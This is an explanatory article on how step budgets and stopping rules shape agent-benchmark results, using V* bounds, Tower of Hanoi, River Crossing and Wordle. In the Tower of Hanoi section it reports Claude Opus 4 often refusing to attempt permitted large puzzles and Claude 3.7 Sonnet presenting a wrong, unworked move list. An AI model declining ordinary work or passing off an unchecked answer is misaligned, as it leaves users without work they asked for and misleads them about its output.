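# Step Budgets in Agent Benchmarks: When the Limit Decides the Result, and How to Tell

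## What does a step budget do to a benchmark result?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system must complete by taking actions, such as repairing a code repository, tracking down a record across several databases, or finding the flaw in a compiled program. Software called the harness runs the model's commands and returns the results. When the run ends, a scorer marks it as a success or a failure. Benchmark designers also set a *step budget*, a limit on the number of actions, turns, tokens or attempts an agent gets in one run.

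Designers usually set the step budget for practical reasons, but it can decide the result by itself. The score carries little information about the agent when no behaviour could succeed in the steps allowed, or when the rules for ending a run let almost any behaviour pass.

### The loop, and why designers cut it off

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard model of such a run. An agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the action changes the world, which produces the next observation. The agent never sees the state of the world directly. For example, a robot in an office building with similar corridors can't tell where it is from one observation, so it has to combine that observation with a memory of its earlier moves. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from everything the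 agent has observed so far. For a language-model agent, the observation might be the output of a shell command and the action the next command.

Kaelbling and colleagues' model has no separate category for information-gathering actions, so reading a file uses a step just as editing it does. A step budget therefore limits what an agent can learn as well as what it can do.

Without a limit, the loop may never end. *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, mentions models that get stuck on a task they can't realistically finish, and commands that hang indefinitely. Every call to a model also costs money. The software therefore lets users cap clock time, working time (clock time minus waits, such as for an overloaded model provider), messages, turns, tokens and dollars spent.

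These units limit an agent in different ways. A turn is one call to the model, and each tool result counts as another message, so an agent that makes one tool call per turn reaches a 30-message cap in about fourteen turns. By default, a token cap counts both input and output, and the input grows with the conversation, so late turns tend to use more tokens than early ones. A dollar cap gives a cheap model more turns than an expensive one.

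Benchmarks measure their budgets in different units. *EpiBench* (2026), on research workflows, caps tool calls. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run, caps tokens at 5 million. *Reveree* (2026), on reverse engineering, starts with an allowance of $3 per challenge. In *DetourBench* (2026), agents look for evidence in linked records, and each access to a record counts against the budget. It also needs a cap on model turns, because a model that never opened a record could otherwise continue forever without using any of its budget.

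### How runs end

The *stopping rule* is the set of all conditions that end a run, including an exhausted budget. A *DetourBench* run ends when the agent succeeds, commits irreversibly to a wrong answer, makes a final submission, or reaches the cap on accesses or turns. In other harnesses, a run may also end because of a crash or because a detector halts a stalled agent.

*Reveree* sorts 852 failed runs by how they ended. Half exhausted the budget, a quarter gave up, 19% reached a cap on planning rounds, and tool errors and timeouts make up the rest. The mix varies widely by system. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave up in 98% of its failures, while two of the Claude models ran out of money in 85% and 95% of theirs.

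A limit can also affect results when nobody chose it as a budget. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial agent service. Of the 1,602 runs, 1,354 stopped cleanly, 224 filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), 14 ended in an error and 10 broke off in the middle of a tool call. Three language models judged the results, and a majority of the three accepted 47% of the runs that stopped cleanly and none of the others.

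### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, distinguishes between finishing and running out of time. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library that provides a standard interface between learning programs and their environments, calls these *termination* and *truncation*. A run terminates when it reaches a state that ends the task, such as a win or a crash, and is truncated when time runs out while the task could have gone on. The paper's example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the race terminates at the finish line, a driver can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the race ends before the crash. If the experimenter only cuts the run off there, the driver should take the last corner as though more laps followed.

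A learning program has to treat termination and truncation differently. After termination, no more reward can follow, so the final state's value is zero. After truncation, more reward could still have followed, so the program should estimate the final state's value. OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, reported both endings through a single "done" signal, which caused errors in a good deal of code. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a popular learning algorithm got the distinction right, according to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. A benchmark table with a single pass-or-fail column also merges the two endings.

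A step budget can be part of the task or an outside interruption, depending on the purpose. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue that when the limit is part of the task, the time left is part of the situation, and the agent needs to see it. In one of their test cases, an agent on a small grid has three steps to reach one of two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, and loses a point for every move. From some squares, it can't reach either goal in three steps. An agent that can see the time left learns to stand still on those squares, while one that can't see it heads for the nearest goal anyway and loses points.

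The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* turns this into a rule. A limit inherent in the task counts as termination, and the agent's observations must then include the time remaining. A limit imposed from outside, which the agent doesn't know about, counts as truncation. Agent benchmarks fit this rule awkwardly because a cap meant to limit spending comes from outside the task but is scored like a deadline within it, and the agent may or may not be told about it. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the outcome of a run cut off by such a cap as unobserved. In statistical terms, the run is censored.

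### What a recorded failure leaves out

In UK AISI's software, runs that hit a limit still get a score, nearly always "incorrect". *DetourBench* shows that very different failures can get the same zero. An agent may have stopped one access short of the goal, used its whole budget far from it, or committed to a wrong answer. On the benchmark's 25 longer tasks, 95 of 99 failures were runs that exhausted the budget, and 47 of those ended within two accesses of success. These distances make the agents look somewhat closer to success than they were, because they were computed by an exhaustive search with complete knowledge of the task. An agent that didn't know which two accesses to make could need more.

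An agent can also stop within its budget without having finished the task. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the harness cut off 21 of 60 runs at 5 million tokens. In another run, the agent decided that its workload held 49 items, when it held millions. It delivered 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused, so a larger budget would not have helped.

Discarding truncated runs does not solve the problem. In *K-Bench*, two of the nine models had truncated transcripts on more than half of their runs and two others had none, so leaving those runs out would raise the scores of some of the weakest systems. Context window size does not explain the difference, since two models with identical windows of about a million tokens had truncation rates of 53% and 0%. Brueckner and colleagues attribute it to how fast a model fills its window. It seems better to report how each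 run ended alongside its score. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, analyses wrong answers separately from incomplete runs. Most of the wrong answers came from faulty reasoning or failed retrieval, whereas most of the incomplete runs got stuck in loops or used up their messages.

### Best achievable success

Knowing how a run ended still does not settle whether it could have gone better. For that one needs a standard that does not depend on the agent. The *best achievable success*, written V*, is the highest probability of success that any policy has from a given point, using only what the agent has been told and the steps that remain. Write h for the history of actions and observations so far and k for the number of steps left:

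```
V*(h, k) = max over policies π of  P(success within k more steps | h, π)
```

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, define the same quantity without a step limit, for strategies that see only the observable history. With a limit, one can work backwards from the end of the run:

```
V*(h, 0) = 0
V*(h, k) = max over actions a of  Σ_o P(o | h, a) · V*(h followed by a and o, k − 1)
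```

Here V* is 1 once the run has succeeded and 0 once the stopping rule has ended it without success. To score each available action, we multiply the probability of each observation o that might follow by the best chance of success from there with one step fewer, then add up the results. The best action has the highest total.

The same history can have a high V* with ten steps left and a low one with two. The best action can change too. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent on its last step will generally choose very differently from one with many steps left. V* describes the best policy, whereas Raghu and colleagues use the probability that one particular agent goes on to succeed from its current history. With the same steps left, that probability can never exceed V*, and the gap between them is the most that better decisions could add to the agent's chance of success.

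Computing V* exactly is infeasible for most realistic tasks. Fijalkow and colleagues recall that even deciding whether some strategy reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the work can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Without a step limit, no algorithm can approximate the value for every problem of this type, even to within a third. V* is therefore mainly a definition to reason with and a quantity to bound from above or below.

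### Ten doors

A key is behind one of ten identical doors, and an agent may open two. Each door is equally likely to hide the key, so an agent that opens two different doors finds it 20% of the time. How it chooses the doors and how long it reasons beforehand don't change this, because it can't observe any difference between the unopened doors.

A solver that knew which of the ten identical doors hid the key would need to open only one. This is the *full-information minimum*, the fewest steps needed by a solver that already knows everything hidden in the task. *DetourBench* sets its budgets at one and a half times this minimum, so a task with a minimum of 12 accesses gets 18. A budget of two openings is more generous, at twice the minimum, yet four runs in five still fail. *DetourBench* states explicitly that its minimum is not the number of steps the best policy would need with partial information.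 It narrows the gap between the two by putting all the necessary evidence on the shortest route. But the full-information solver can still pick the right one of several lookalikes first, and that accounts for its whole advantage in the ten-door task.

The doors are a simplified case of an older problem. *Approximation and Heuristic Algorithms for Probabilistic Physical Search on General Graphs* (2015) studies a searcher on a fixed budget who must travel between sites, each with its own price and chance of having the item. In that problem the route matters a great deal, so a good planner does better than a poor one.

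A *full trap* is a task, or a point within a run, where the rules and the remaining budget hold V* at zero. If the key also had to be turned in a lock, and turning it took a separate action, a budget of one action would make the task a full trap from the start. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) uses "dead end" for a state from which the best achievable probability of reaching the goal is zero however long the agent has. A budget also creates full traps in states that are not dead ends. For example, an agent five steps from the goal is in a full trap if it has only four steps left, even though it could still succeed with five.

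A *partial trap* keeps V* well below one but leaves success possible, as the ten doors do. The threshold for "well below" is a matter of judgment.

In a *forced success*, the stopping rule or the scorer lets an agent pass without the ability that the task is meant to test. In the door example, this would happen if the scorer checked only that the agent had opened two doors. The sign of a forced success is that a policy with none of the relevant ability also does well. A V* near one isn't enough to identify it, because a sound task may have that too.

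*Structural luck* is the part of a result that comes from the task instance, or from chance events in it, rather than from the quality of the agent's decisions. Suppose two equally sensible agents each attempt the door task once, with the key hidden at random for each. The chance that exactly one finds it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, and a results table would then rank that agent above the other. Repeating the task helps only if the key moves between runs. Benchmarks usually freeze their tasks, and if the key is always behind the second door, an agent that works from left to right will pass every time.

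### Two questions about a failed run

V* at the start of the run shows whether any policy could have succeeded. It depends on the task, its rules and its budget. The budget was *binding* if this agent would have succeeded with more steps, which also depends on the agent.

Whether an agent could have succeeded within its budget is a separate question from whether it would have succeeded with more steps. An agent that opens two new doors and finds nothing could have succeeded, and would have with eight more openings. An agent that keeps opening the same wrong door could also have succeeded, but no larger budget would have helped it. If the lock is added and only one action is allowed, neither agent can succeed, though the agent that tries new doors still would with more steps.

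*CrossPloit* (2026) asks an agent to adapt a working attack on one version of a web application to another version, which is not always possible. It uses a large step budget because a small one might label an attack impossible to adapt when the agent had only run out of steps. When *Reveree* relaxed the step budget and other limits, only 10 to 15% of failures became successes. That figure measures how often the limits caused those particular agents to fail. It doesn't show that the remaining challenges were unsolvable, since a better policy might have solved many of them under the original limits.

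## When is failure certain, or an error rate fixed, before the first move?

V* is usually too hard to compute, but simple arithmetic can sometimes give an upper bound on it before anyone runs an agent. The bound may come from the length of the shortest solution, the number of answers an agent can collect, or noise in those answers. It applies to every policy, so no agent can have an expected score above it.

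### When the shortest solution is too long

The simplest ceiling compares the full-information minimum, L, with the budget, B:

```
if L > B, then V* = 0
```

An agent that has to discover information can't finish a task in fewer steps than the best possible solver that already has it. If that solver can't finish within the step limit, the agent is certain to fail.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may not place a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again, onto the largest disk. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves. The player can see the whole puzzle, so this is also the full-information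 minimum.

If a language model has to write out all the moves in one reply, the cap on tokens becomes the budget. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a critique of puzzle experiments at Apple, put the cost at ten tokens a move after checking with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Under a cap of 64,000 tokens, 12 disks fit and 13 don't:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens at ten a move | Share of a 64,000-token cap |
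|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The exact threshold depends on the tokenizer. Thirteen disks would fit if each move took fewer than 7.8 tokens. Fifteen would need fewer than two tokens per move, which is hardly possible when each move must name a disk and two pegs.

Some tasks have no solution of any length. L is then infinite, and the starting position is a dead end.

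### When there are too few answers

An agent may have enough steps to carry out a solution but too few to find out which solution is the right one. Suppose the target is one of N equally likely possibilities. The agent may ask T questions, each with k possible answers, and then makes one final guess. Under a fixed policy the first question is always the same, the second depends only on the first answer, and so on. The run can therefore unfold in at most k^T ways, each ending in one guess. The policy can name at most k^T different targets, which gives

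```
success ≤ k^T / N     (and never more than 1)
```

Choosing questions at random doesn't help, because a random policy is a mixture of fixed policies and can't do better than the best of them.

Eight yes/no questions have 2^8 = 256 possible sets of answers, so an agent looking for one of 1,000 targets can succeed at most 25.6% of the time. It can reach this maximum if it may ask about any group of targets, by halving the field with each question until three or four candidates remain and then picking one. With ten questions it could always succeed, since 2^10 is 1,024.

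The formula holds only if the targets are equally likely. If some are more likely, the ceiling is the combined probability of the k^T most likely targets, so an agent that knows which targets those are can exceed 25.6%.

In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state the same limit in bits. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit and an answer with k possible values at most log₂ k bits, so T answers carry at most T·log₂ k. Their benchmark is a scientific version of Twenty Questions. A model reads the research problem that a published paper addressed, then tries to recover the paper's central idea by asking up to 100 questions. A second model, which has read the paper, replies yes, no or unknown. With three possible replies, 100 answers supply at most about 158 bits. The bound covers only the information in the answers, so a model that had already thought of the right idea could do well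 with very few questions.

### When the answers are noisy

Noise can fix an error rate even when the answers are more than numerous enough. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely, and an agent has five flips to decide which. Five flips can come out in 32 ways, far more than the two possibilities to separate, so the counting limit rules nothing out. But either coin can produce any of those 32 sequences. The best the agent can do is name the coin that makes the observed sequence more likely, and it will be wrong whenever the other coin produced it. For two equally likely hypotheses A and B, and possible observations x, the smallest achievable error is

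```
minimum error = ½ · Σ_x min( P(x | A), P(x | B) )
```

For the coin, the best rule is to go with whichever side came up more often. The error rate is then the chance that the 60% coin shows two heads or fewer:

```
0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4⁴) + 10(0.6²)(0.4³) = 0.317
```

So any reasoner is wrong at least 31.7% of the time. The error falls slowly with more flips, from 40% after one to 35.2% after three. A fourth flip doesn't help, because it can only confirm the existing majority or produce a tie. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 65 flips.

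*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out limits of this kind for ORACLE, a benchmark in which a model probes a hidden rule for a set number of turns and then answers questions about it. Some hidden rules describe opponents that play at random with fixed odds. The number of observations needed to learn those odds grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many observations.

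Some noise can be overcome completely because it is limited. In one ORACLE puzzle, the model looks for a heavy coin among 100, using a scale that gives one false reading in every ten. Seven truthful yes/no answers would be enough, since they can distinguish 2^7 = 128 possibilities. Yin and colleagues estimate that the false reading raises the minimum to 10 or 11, because the model must in effect also work out which reading was false. The benchmark's main setting allows ten turns.

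Noise can also be unintentional. In *RE-SEARCH*, the answering model's responses matched human labels on 94% of 795 answers and swapped yes and no in 1.1%. At that rate, a game of 100 questions would contain about one reversed answer on average.

### Why a task within the limits may still be out of reach

These formulas give ceilings on V*, so they can show that a task is hopeless but not that it is feasible. In Yin and colleagues' version of Wordle, for example, the player looks for an eight-letter word and learns after each guess whether each letter is in the right place, elsewhere in the word, or absent. This allows 3^8 = 6,561 patterns, and the dictionary holds only about 5,000 words, so their information bound is one guess.

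No player can guarantee to identify the word after one guess, because many words in the dictionary produce the same pattern. After the guess COMPUTER, for instance, FLASHING and SLASHING both come back with every letter absent. The bound counts all theoretically possible patterns and does not account for how real words are distributed among them. Yin and colleagues put the worst case at two or three guesses.

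Even when a quick method exists, an agent may not find it. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet, so a single query containing the whole alphabet reveals the rule. Yet the best of the 2025 models that Yin and colleagues tested reached 64% accuracy with ten turns, and leading models often queried one letter at a time. In *RE-SEARCH*, three of the six models gained almost nothing from the last 70 of their 100 questions, though each answer could in principle have carried more than one bit of information. Weaker models improved by over a point on the ten-point scale when they could choose from questions proposed by several models, so they had been missing useful questions.

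An estimated minimum above the budget doesn't prove that failure is certain unless the estimate is a true lower bound. Yin and colleagues estimate a minimum of 11 to 14 queries for one ORACLE circuit with ten input wires, where the budget is ten. Eleven is the number of queries needed to set every wire to zero once and then switch on each of the ten in turn. If that strategy works, 11 queries are enough, but ten might be too. A model that only partly understands the circuit can also earn some credit, because its score is the share of unseen inputs it gets right. The best model listed reached 24%.

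In Quordle, each guess counts towards four hidden words at once. Solving it takes an estimated minimum of 8 to 12 guesses, and the best model listed scored zero in ten turns. The human results don't show whether ten turns are enough, because in one of the paper's tables people used about 15 turns on Quordle, while in another they solved all the hard puzzles with ten.

### How the stopping rule decides which error appears

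An agent that can't gather enough evidence in time still has to end its run. The shortage of evidence appears in the results as wrong answers if the stopping rule forces a guess, and as timeouts if the agent keeps looking until the budget runs out. It can also appear as abstentions if the rule lets the agent decline to answer.

In the task with 1,000 targets and eight questions, the type of error can change completely while the success rate hardly changes. An agent that must guess does best by halving the remaining targets with each question, and is right 25.6% of the time. An agent that answers only when certain should first ask whether the target is in a group of 128. If it is, the seven remaining questions are exactly enough to identify it. If not, the agent should ask about 64 of the others, then 32, and so on down to a single target. These groups add up to 255 targets, so the agent identifies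 the target with certainty 25.5% of the time and otherwise knows that it hasn't found it.

| What the agent does | Correct | Wrong answer | Timeout | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must guess after eight questions | 25.6% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers only when certain, otherwise keeps looking until cut off | 25.5% | 0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Answers only when certain, otherwise abstains | 25.5% | 0% | 0% | 74.5% |

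All three agents ran out of questions, but a reader who saw only the failures might think the first reasons poorly, the second is slow and the third is cautious.

The scoring determines which of these behaviours is sensible. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing, an agent should always guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With four equally likely candidates left, guessing helps only if the penalty is below a third of a point.

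When the evidence is noisy, abstaining reduces wrong answers but does not eliminate them. An agent in the five-flip task that answers only when at least four flips agree is right in 33.7% of runs, is wrong in 8.7%, and abstains in the other 57.6%.

ORACLE moves to its test questions when the turns run out, so a model that has learned too little gives wrong answers. *RE-SEARCH* requires a best guess every ten questions and has three judge models rate each guess from 1 to 10, so missing evidence results in a low rating.

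### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute in 2025 was about whether a set of failures came from the models or from limits like these. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. They ran each model 25 times at each size, with a cap of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A simulator checked each answer move by move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. Each attempt was a single reply, without the feedback an agent gets after each action, but the token cap worked as a step budget.

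Past a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. Near that point, the models began to write out less of their reasoning, although most were well below the cap. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities and faced a fundamental limit.

Lawsen replied within days, arguing that the experiments had included impossible puzzles and had counted it as a failure of reasoning when an answer was too long to write out. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the reply, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having intended "obvious satire". Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, dismissed the reply as "an error-ridden joke" in the post *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The reply did contain errors, some of which Lawsen later corrected,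 but its central claims are mathematical, so anyone can check them regardless of Lawsen's intentions.

### River Crossing

In this puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat with k seats. No actor may be in the presence of another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-seat boat for up to three pairs and a three-seat boat for anything larger. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the condition for a solution to exist, citing published proofs:

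```
solvable if and only if  k ≥ 4  or  N ≤ 2k − 1
```

With three seats, the largest solvable puzzle has five pairs, so from six pairs up V* was zero whatever the token cap. A model that correctly answered that no solution exists would also have scored zero, because the simulator accepted only a working list of moves.

This part of the criticism is entirely correct. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They also replied that the models were already failing at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists, and often made their first illegal move as early as move four. This reply is fair because three pairs with two seats satisfies the condition, so the impossible puzzles added failures to the collapse but did not cause it.

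Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. Despite its size, this version is fairly easy because four seats allow a simple routine in which two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and the pattern repeats. Every actor stays with their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The routine fails with three seats because two pairs don't fit in the boat. The model struggled most with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat, at the edge of what is solvable.

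It had little trouble with two-seat puzzles, the type on which the models in Apple's tests failed at three pairs. Those early failures therefore seem genuine, but specific to particular models rather than true of reasoning models in general.

### Tower of Hanoi

The token cap made the largest towers impossible. At ten tokens a move, listing every move for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a June 2025 Alignment Forum post whose author reproduced some of the results, makes the same point about 15 and 20 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the runs above 12 disks.

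However, most of the reported collapses came before nine disks, and Shojaee and colleagues say the collapse starts at seven or eight. A list of moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the cap. The prompt asked models to include complete lists in their working, but even a model that wrote the list twice could fit an 11-disk solution under the cap.

The first version of Lawsen's comment had reached a different result by assuming that a model writes out the full list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, token use would grow with the square of the number of moves, and the cap would allow only six or seven disks, which is where the models collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models don't work this way. Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that most collapses came well before the cap.

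Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A list cut short by a limit would be correct up to the cut, so these early errors are further evidence against the cap as the cause.

Occasional slips could produce this pattern. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would write a flawless 2,550-token list in only about 8% of attempts. That slip rate is a property of the model, and V* is still 1 because a more careful policy could write out all 255 moves within the cap. The slips don't seem to come mainly from the randomness normally used in generating text. When Shojaee and colleagues switched that randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, the model still collapsed at eight disks, where it had scored 18% with the randomness on.

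Lawsen's revised argument is that models give up early because they expect the answer to be too long. The reproduction described in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* provides some evidence for this. Given nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the list of moves would take too many tokens, then gave the correct algorithm and a wrong list that it hadn't worked through. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. The refusal was in effect an abstention, and the unworked list was a forced guess, but a scorer that accepts only a perfect list gives both the same zero as a failed attempt to solve the puzzle.

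This explains some of the zeros from nine disks up, and perhaps part of the drop in working, but not the failures at seven and eight disks. This also doesn't make the cap binding, since a model that stops because it expects to run out of room would stop in the same place under a higher cap.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached, so no single reply had to be long. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to struggle at four disks and often got stuck in loops. Short replies make the cap less of a constraint, but the model still has to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right, so errors can still build up.

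Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from few trials. The models could evidently produce the method, so a score of zero at 15 disks is no evidence that they couldn't. But writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake, and the models failed at the second task at eight disks. Lawsen's criticism of the Tower of Hanoi results therefore holds for the towers whose solutions couldn't fit under the cap, and partly for those where models declined to do the work. The collapse at seven and eight disks showed a real weakness of 2025 models in following a long procedure step by step, but it is little evidence for the much larger claim that there is a fundamental limit on their reasoning.

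## How can a run become unwinnable partway through?

The ceilings in the previous section apply from the first move. V* can also start high and fall during a run. An agent that is almost certain to succeed at step three can have little or no chance by step ten. Either the agent's own action or a chance event can cause the fall, and the run often continues for many steps afterwards.

### Irreversible actions and spent steps

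A single action can make a run unwinnable. In *DetourBench*, committing to a wrong answer ends the run. Suppose an agent has narrowed the answer down to two equally likely records and has enough accesses left to check them, so V* is 1. If it commits to one without checking, its chance of success falls to one half.

A run can continue after an irreversible action has made success impossible. An agent that overwrites the only copy of a file it needs may keep working until its budget runs out. The log then records an exhausted budget, and someone has to go back through the whole run to find the step that caused the failure.

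An agent can also lose a winnable run without damaging anything, by using up steps. In a *DetourBench* task with 18 accesses and a minimum of 12, the agent can make six that bring it no closer to the goal and still succeed. After a seventh, it has 11 left and needs at least 12, so V* is zero. In tasks where the agent has to retrace its wrong turns, each one uses two steps, so three would use up the same margin. V* usually starts to fall before the margin is gone, because an agent that still has to find things out needs more than the minimum. A fruitless step isn't always a mistake, since a search that turns up nothing may still have been the most sensible one to try.

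The rules can also remove moves that would give the agent the information it needs. Wordle is a good example because people play it both with and without such a rule.

### Nine words ending in IGHT

In standard Wordle, the player has six guesses at a five-letter word. After each guess, green marks a letter in the right place, yellow marks one that belongs elsewhere, and gray marks one that is absent. *An Exact Solution to Wordle* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2024) analyses the original version, in which 2,315 words could be the answer and the player may guess any of 12,972.

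Suppose the player knows that the last four letters are IGHT and has three guesses left. Nine words fit: EIGHT, FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT, SIGHT, TIGHT and WIGHT. The player could get here by guessing DOUGH, AUGHT and BIGHT, none of which tests any of the nine possible first letters.

In Wordle's optional hard mode, "Any revealed hints must be used in the subsequent guesses", according to The New York Times' *Wordle* help page. More exactly, Bertsimas and Paskov explain that green letters must stay in place and yellow letters must appear somewhere, but the player may reuse gray letters. With the last four letters green, only the first can change, so each guess tests at most one of the nine words. Three guesses, in any order, find the answer 3/9 of the time.

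In normal mode, the player can guess FILMS, which can't be the answer but tests four first letters at once. If that doesn't identify the word, TOWER does. In this table, G stands for green, Y for yellow and a dash for gray:

| Hidden word | Response to FILMS | Response to TOWER |
|---|---|---|
| FIGHT | G G – – – | not needed |
| LIGHT | – G Y – – | not needed |
| MIGHT | – G – Y – | not needed |
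| SIGHT | – G – – Y | not needed |
| EIGHT | – G – – – | Y – – Y – |
| NIGHT | – G – – – | Y – – – – |
| RIGHT | – G – – – | Y – – – Y |
| TIGHT | – G – – – | G – – – – |
| WIGHT | – G – – – | Y – Y – – |

Guessing FILMS and then, if needed, TOWER guarantees a win. If the answer is one of the first four words, the response to FILMS identifies it, and the player wins on the next guess. The other five words all produce the same response to FILMS, but TOWER separates them and leaves one guess for the answer. Hard mode forbids both guesses because FILMS omits the G, H and T, and TOWER keeps only the T and moves it.

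The candidate words, the evidence and the number of guesses left are the same in both modes, yet V* is 33% in one and 100% in the other. The position is a trap only under the hard-mode rule. The number of guesses left matters too:

| Guesses left | V* in hard mode | V* in normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 22% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% |

The 67% comes from the counting limit in the previous section. A guess has five letters, and each can single out at most one of the nine words, so one guess can sort them into at most six groups. FERMS gives six. FILMS gives only five, because its I is already known, so it would win 56% of the time with two guesses left. With three left, either word works.

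A normal-mode player can also create the trap voluntarily. With three guesses left, a player who spends them all on words ending in IGHT wins only 33% of the time, as in hard mode. Trying LIGHT first and then, if it is wrong, using FERMS before the final guess raises that to 78%. LIGHT is right in one of the nine cases, and FERMS followed by a final guess wins in six of the other eight.

Many people seem to play this way. *Semantic, Orthographic, and Morphological Biases in Humans' Wordle Gameplay* (Liang, Kabbara and colleagues, 2025) compared players' guesses posted on Reddit with those of a near-optimal program given the same evidence. The players' guesses were more similar to their previous guesses than the program's were, and the difference was large when players had one or two green letters. Some players may have been using hard mode, which would have forced part of this similarity.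 According to Tom's Guide's *'Half the alphabet could have been the start letter'*, an answer with many possible first letters was ending players' winning streaks on 3 September 2026.

### Who is responsible for a trap?

Falling into a trap reflects the agent's skill if an earlier choice could have avoided it, but is at least partly luck if every policy risks it. V* can separate skill from luck because its value before an action already averages over everything the best action might reveal. The best action leaves V* unchanged on average, so any expected loss comes from choosing a worse one.

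The normal-mode player who guesses LIGHT with three guesses left can lose V* through both a poor choice and bad luck. Choosing LIGHT lowers the chance of success from 100% to 78%. If LIGHT is wrong, bad luck lowers it further, to 75%. If LIGHT is right, good luck raises it back to 100% and hides the poor choice. A win or a loss alone therefore doesn't show how well the agent played. Adding up these changes over many runs is one way to compare agents fairly.

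Responsibility also depends on how far back one looks. Someone handed the hard-mode position with three guesses left will lose two times in three even with perfect play. But the player who got there through DOUGH, AUGHT and BIGHT chose all three words. BIGHT was a clear mistake, because after AUGHT only the nine words were left and all of them contained an I, so BIGHT could neither win nor reveal anything. It lowered V* from 4/9 to 3/9, but most of the loss came from the first two guesses.

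The same applies to a benchmark that starts agents from a saved position partway through a task. These agents aren't responsible for a trap that was already there, but an agent that played from the beginning might be. For example, in one level of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games, an early choice shut players out of the best score. Determining whether the agent could have avoided the trap requires knowing V* at the start.

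### What the exact solution of Wordle settles

Bertsimas and Paskov worked this out for Wordle with a backward calculation like the one for V*, except that theirs minimises the average number of guesses and counts a loss as infinitely many guesses. Any strategy with a finite average must therefore win every time. Their calculation represents a position by the words that could still be the answer and, in hard mode, also by the guesses that are still legal. Solving the normal game took days on a 64-core computer.

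The best strategy opens with SALET in both modes and averages 3.421 guesses in normal mode and 3.508 in hard mode. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and Bertsekas (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Wordle* that Alex Selby had already published the same averages, so two separate calculations agree. The strategy never needs more than five guesses in normal mode but sometimes needs all six in hard mode. A different hard-mode strategy guarantees a win within five, according to Northeastern's *Here's how to win at Wordle, every time*, an article about work by Lessard and others.

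V* is therefore 1 at the start of the game in both modes. Every loss on the original word list, including those among the IGHT words, follows from at least one choice that a better strategy would have avoided. Hard mode contains traps that normal mode doesn't, but perfect play avoids them with an average of less than a tenth of an extra guess.

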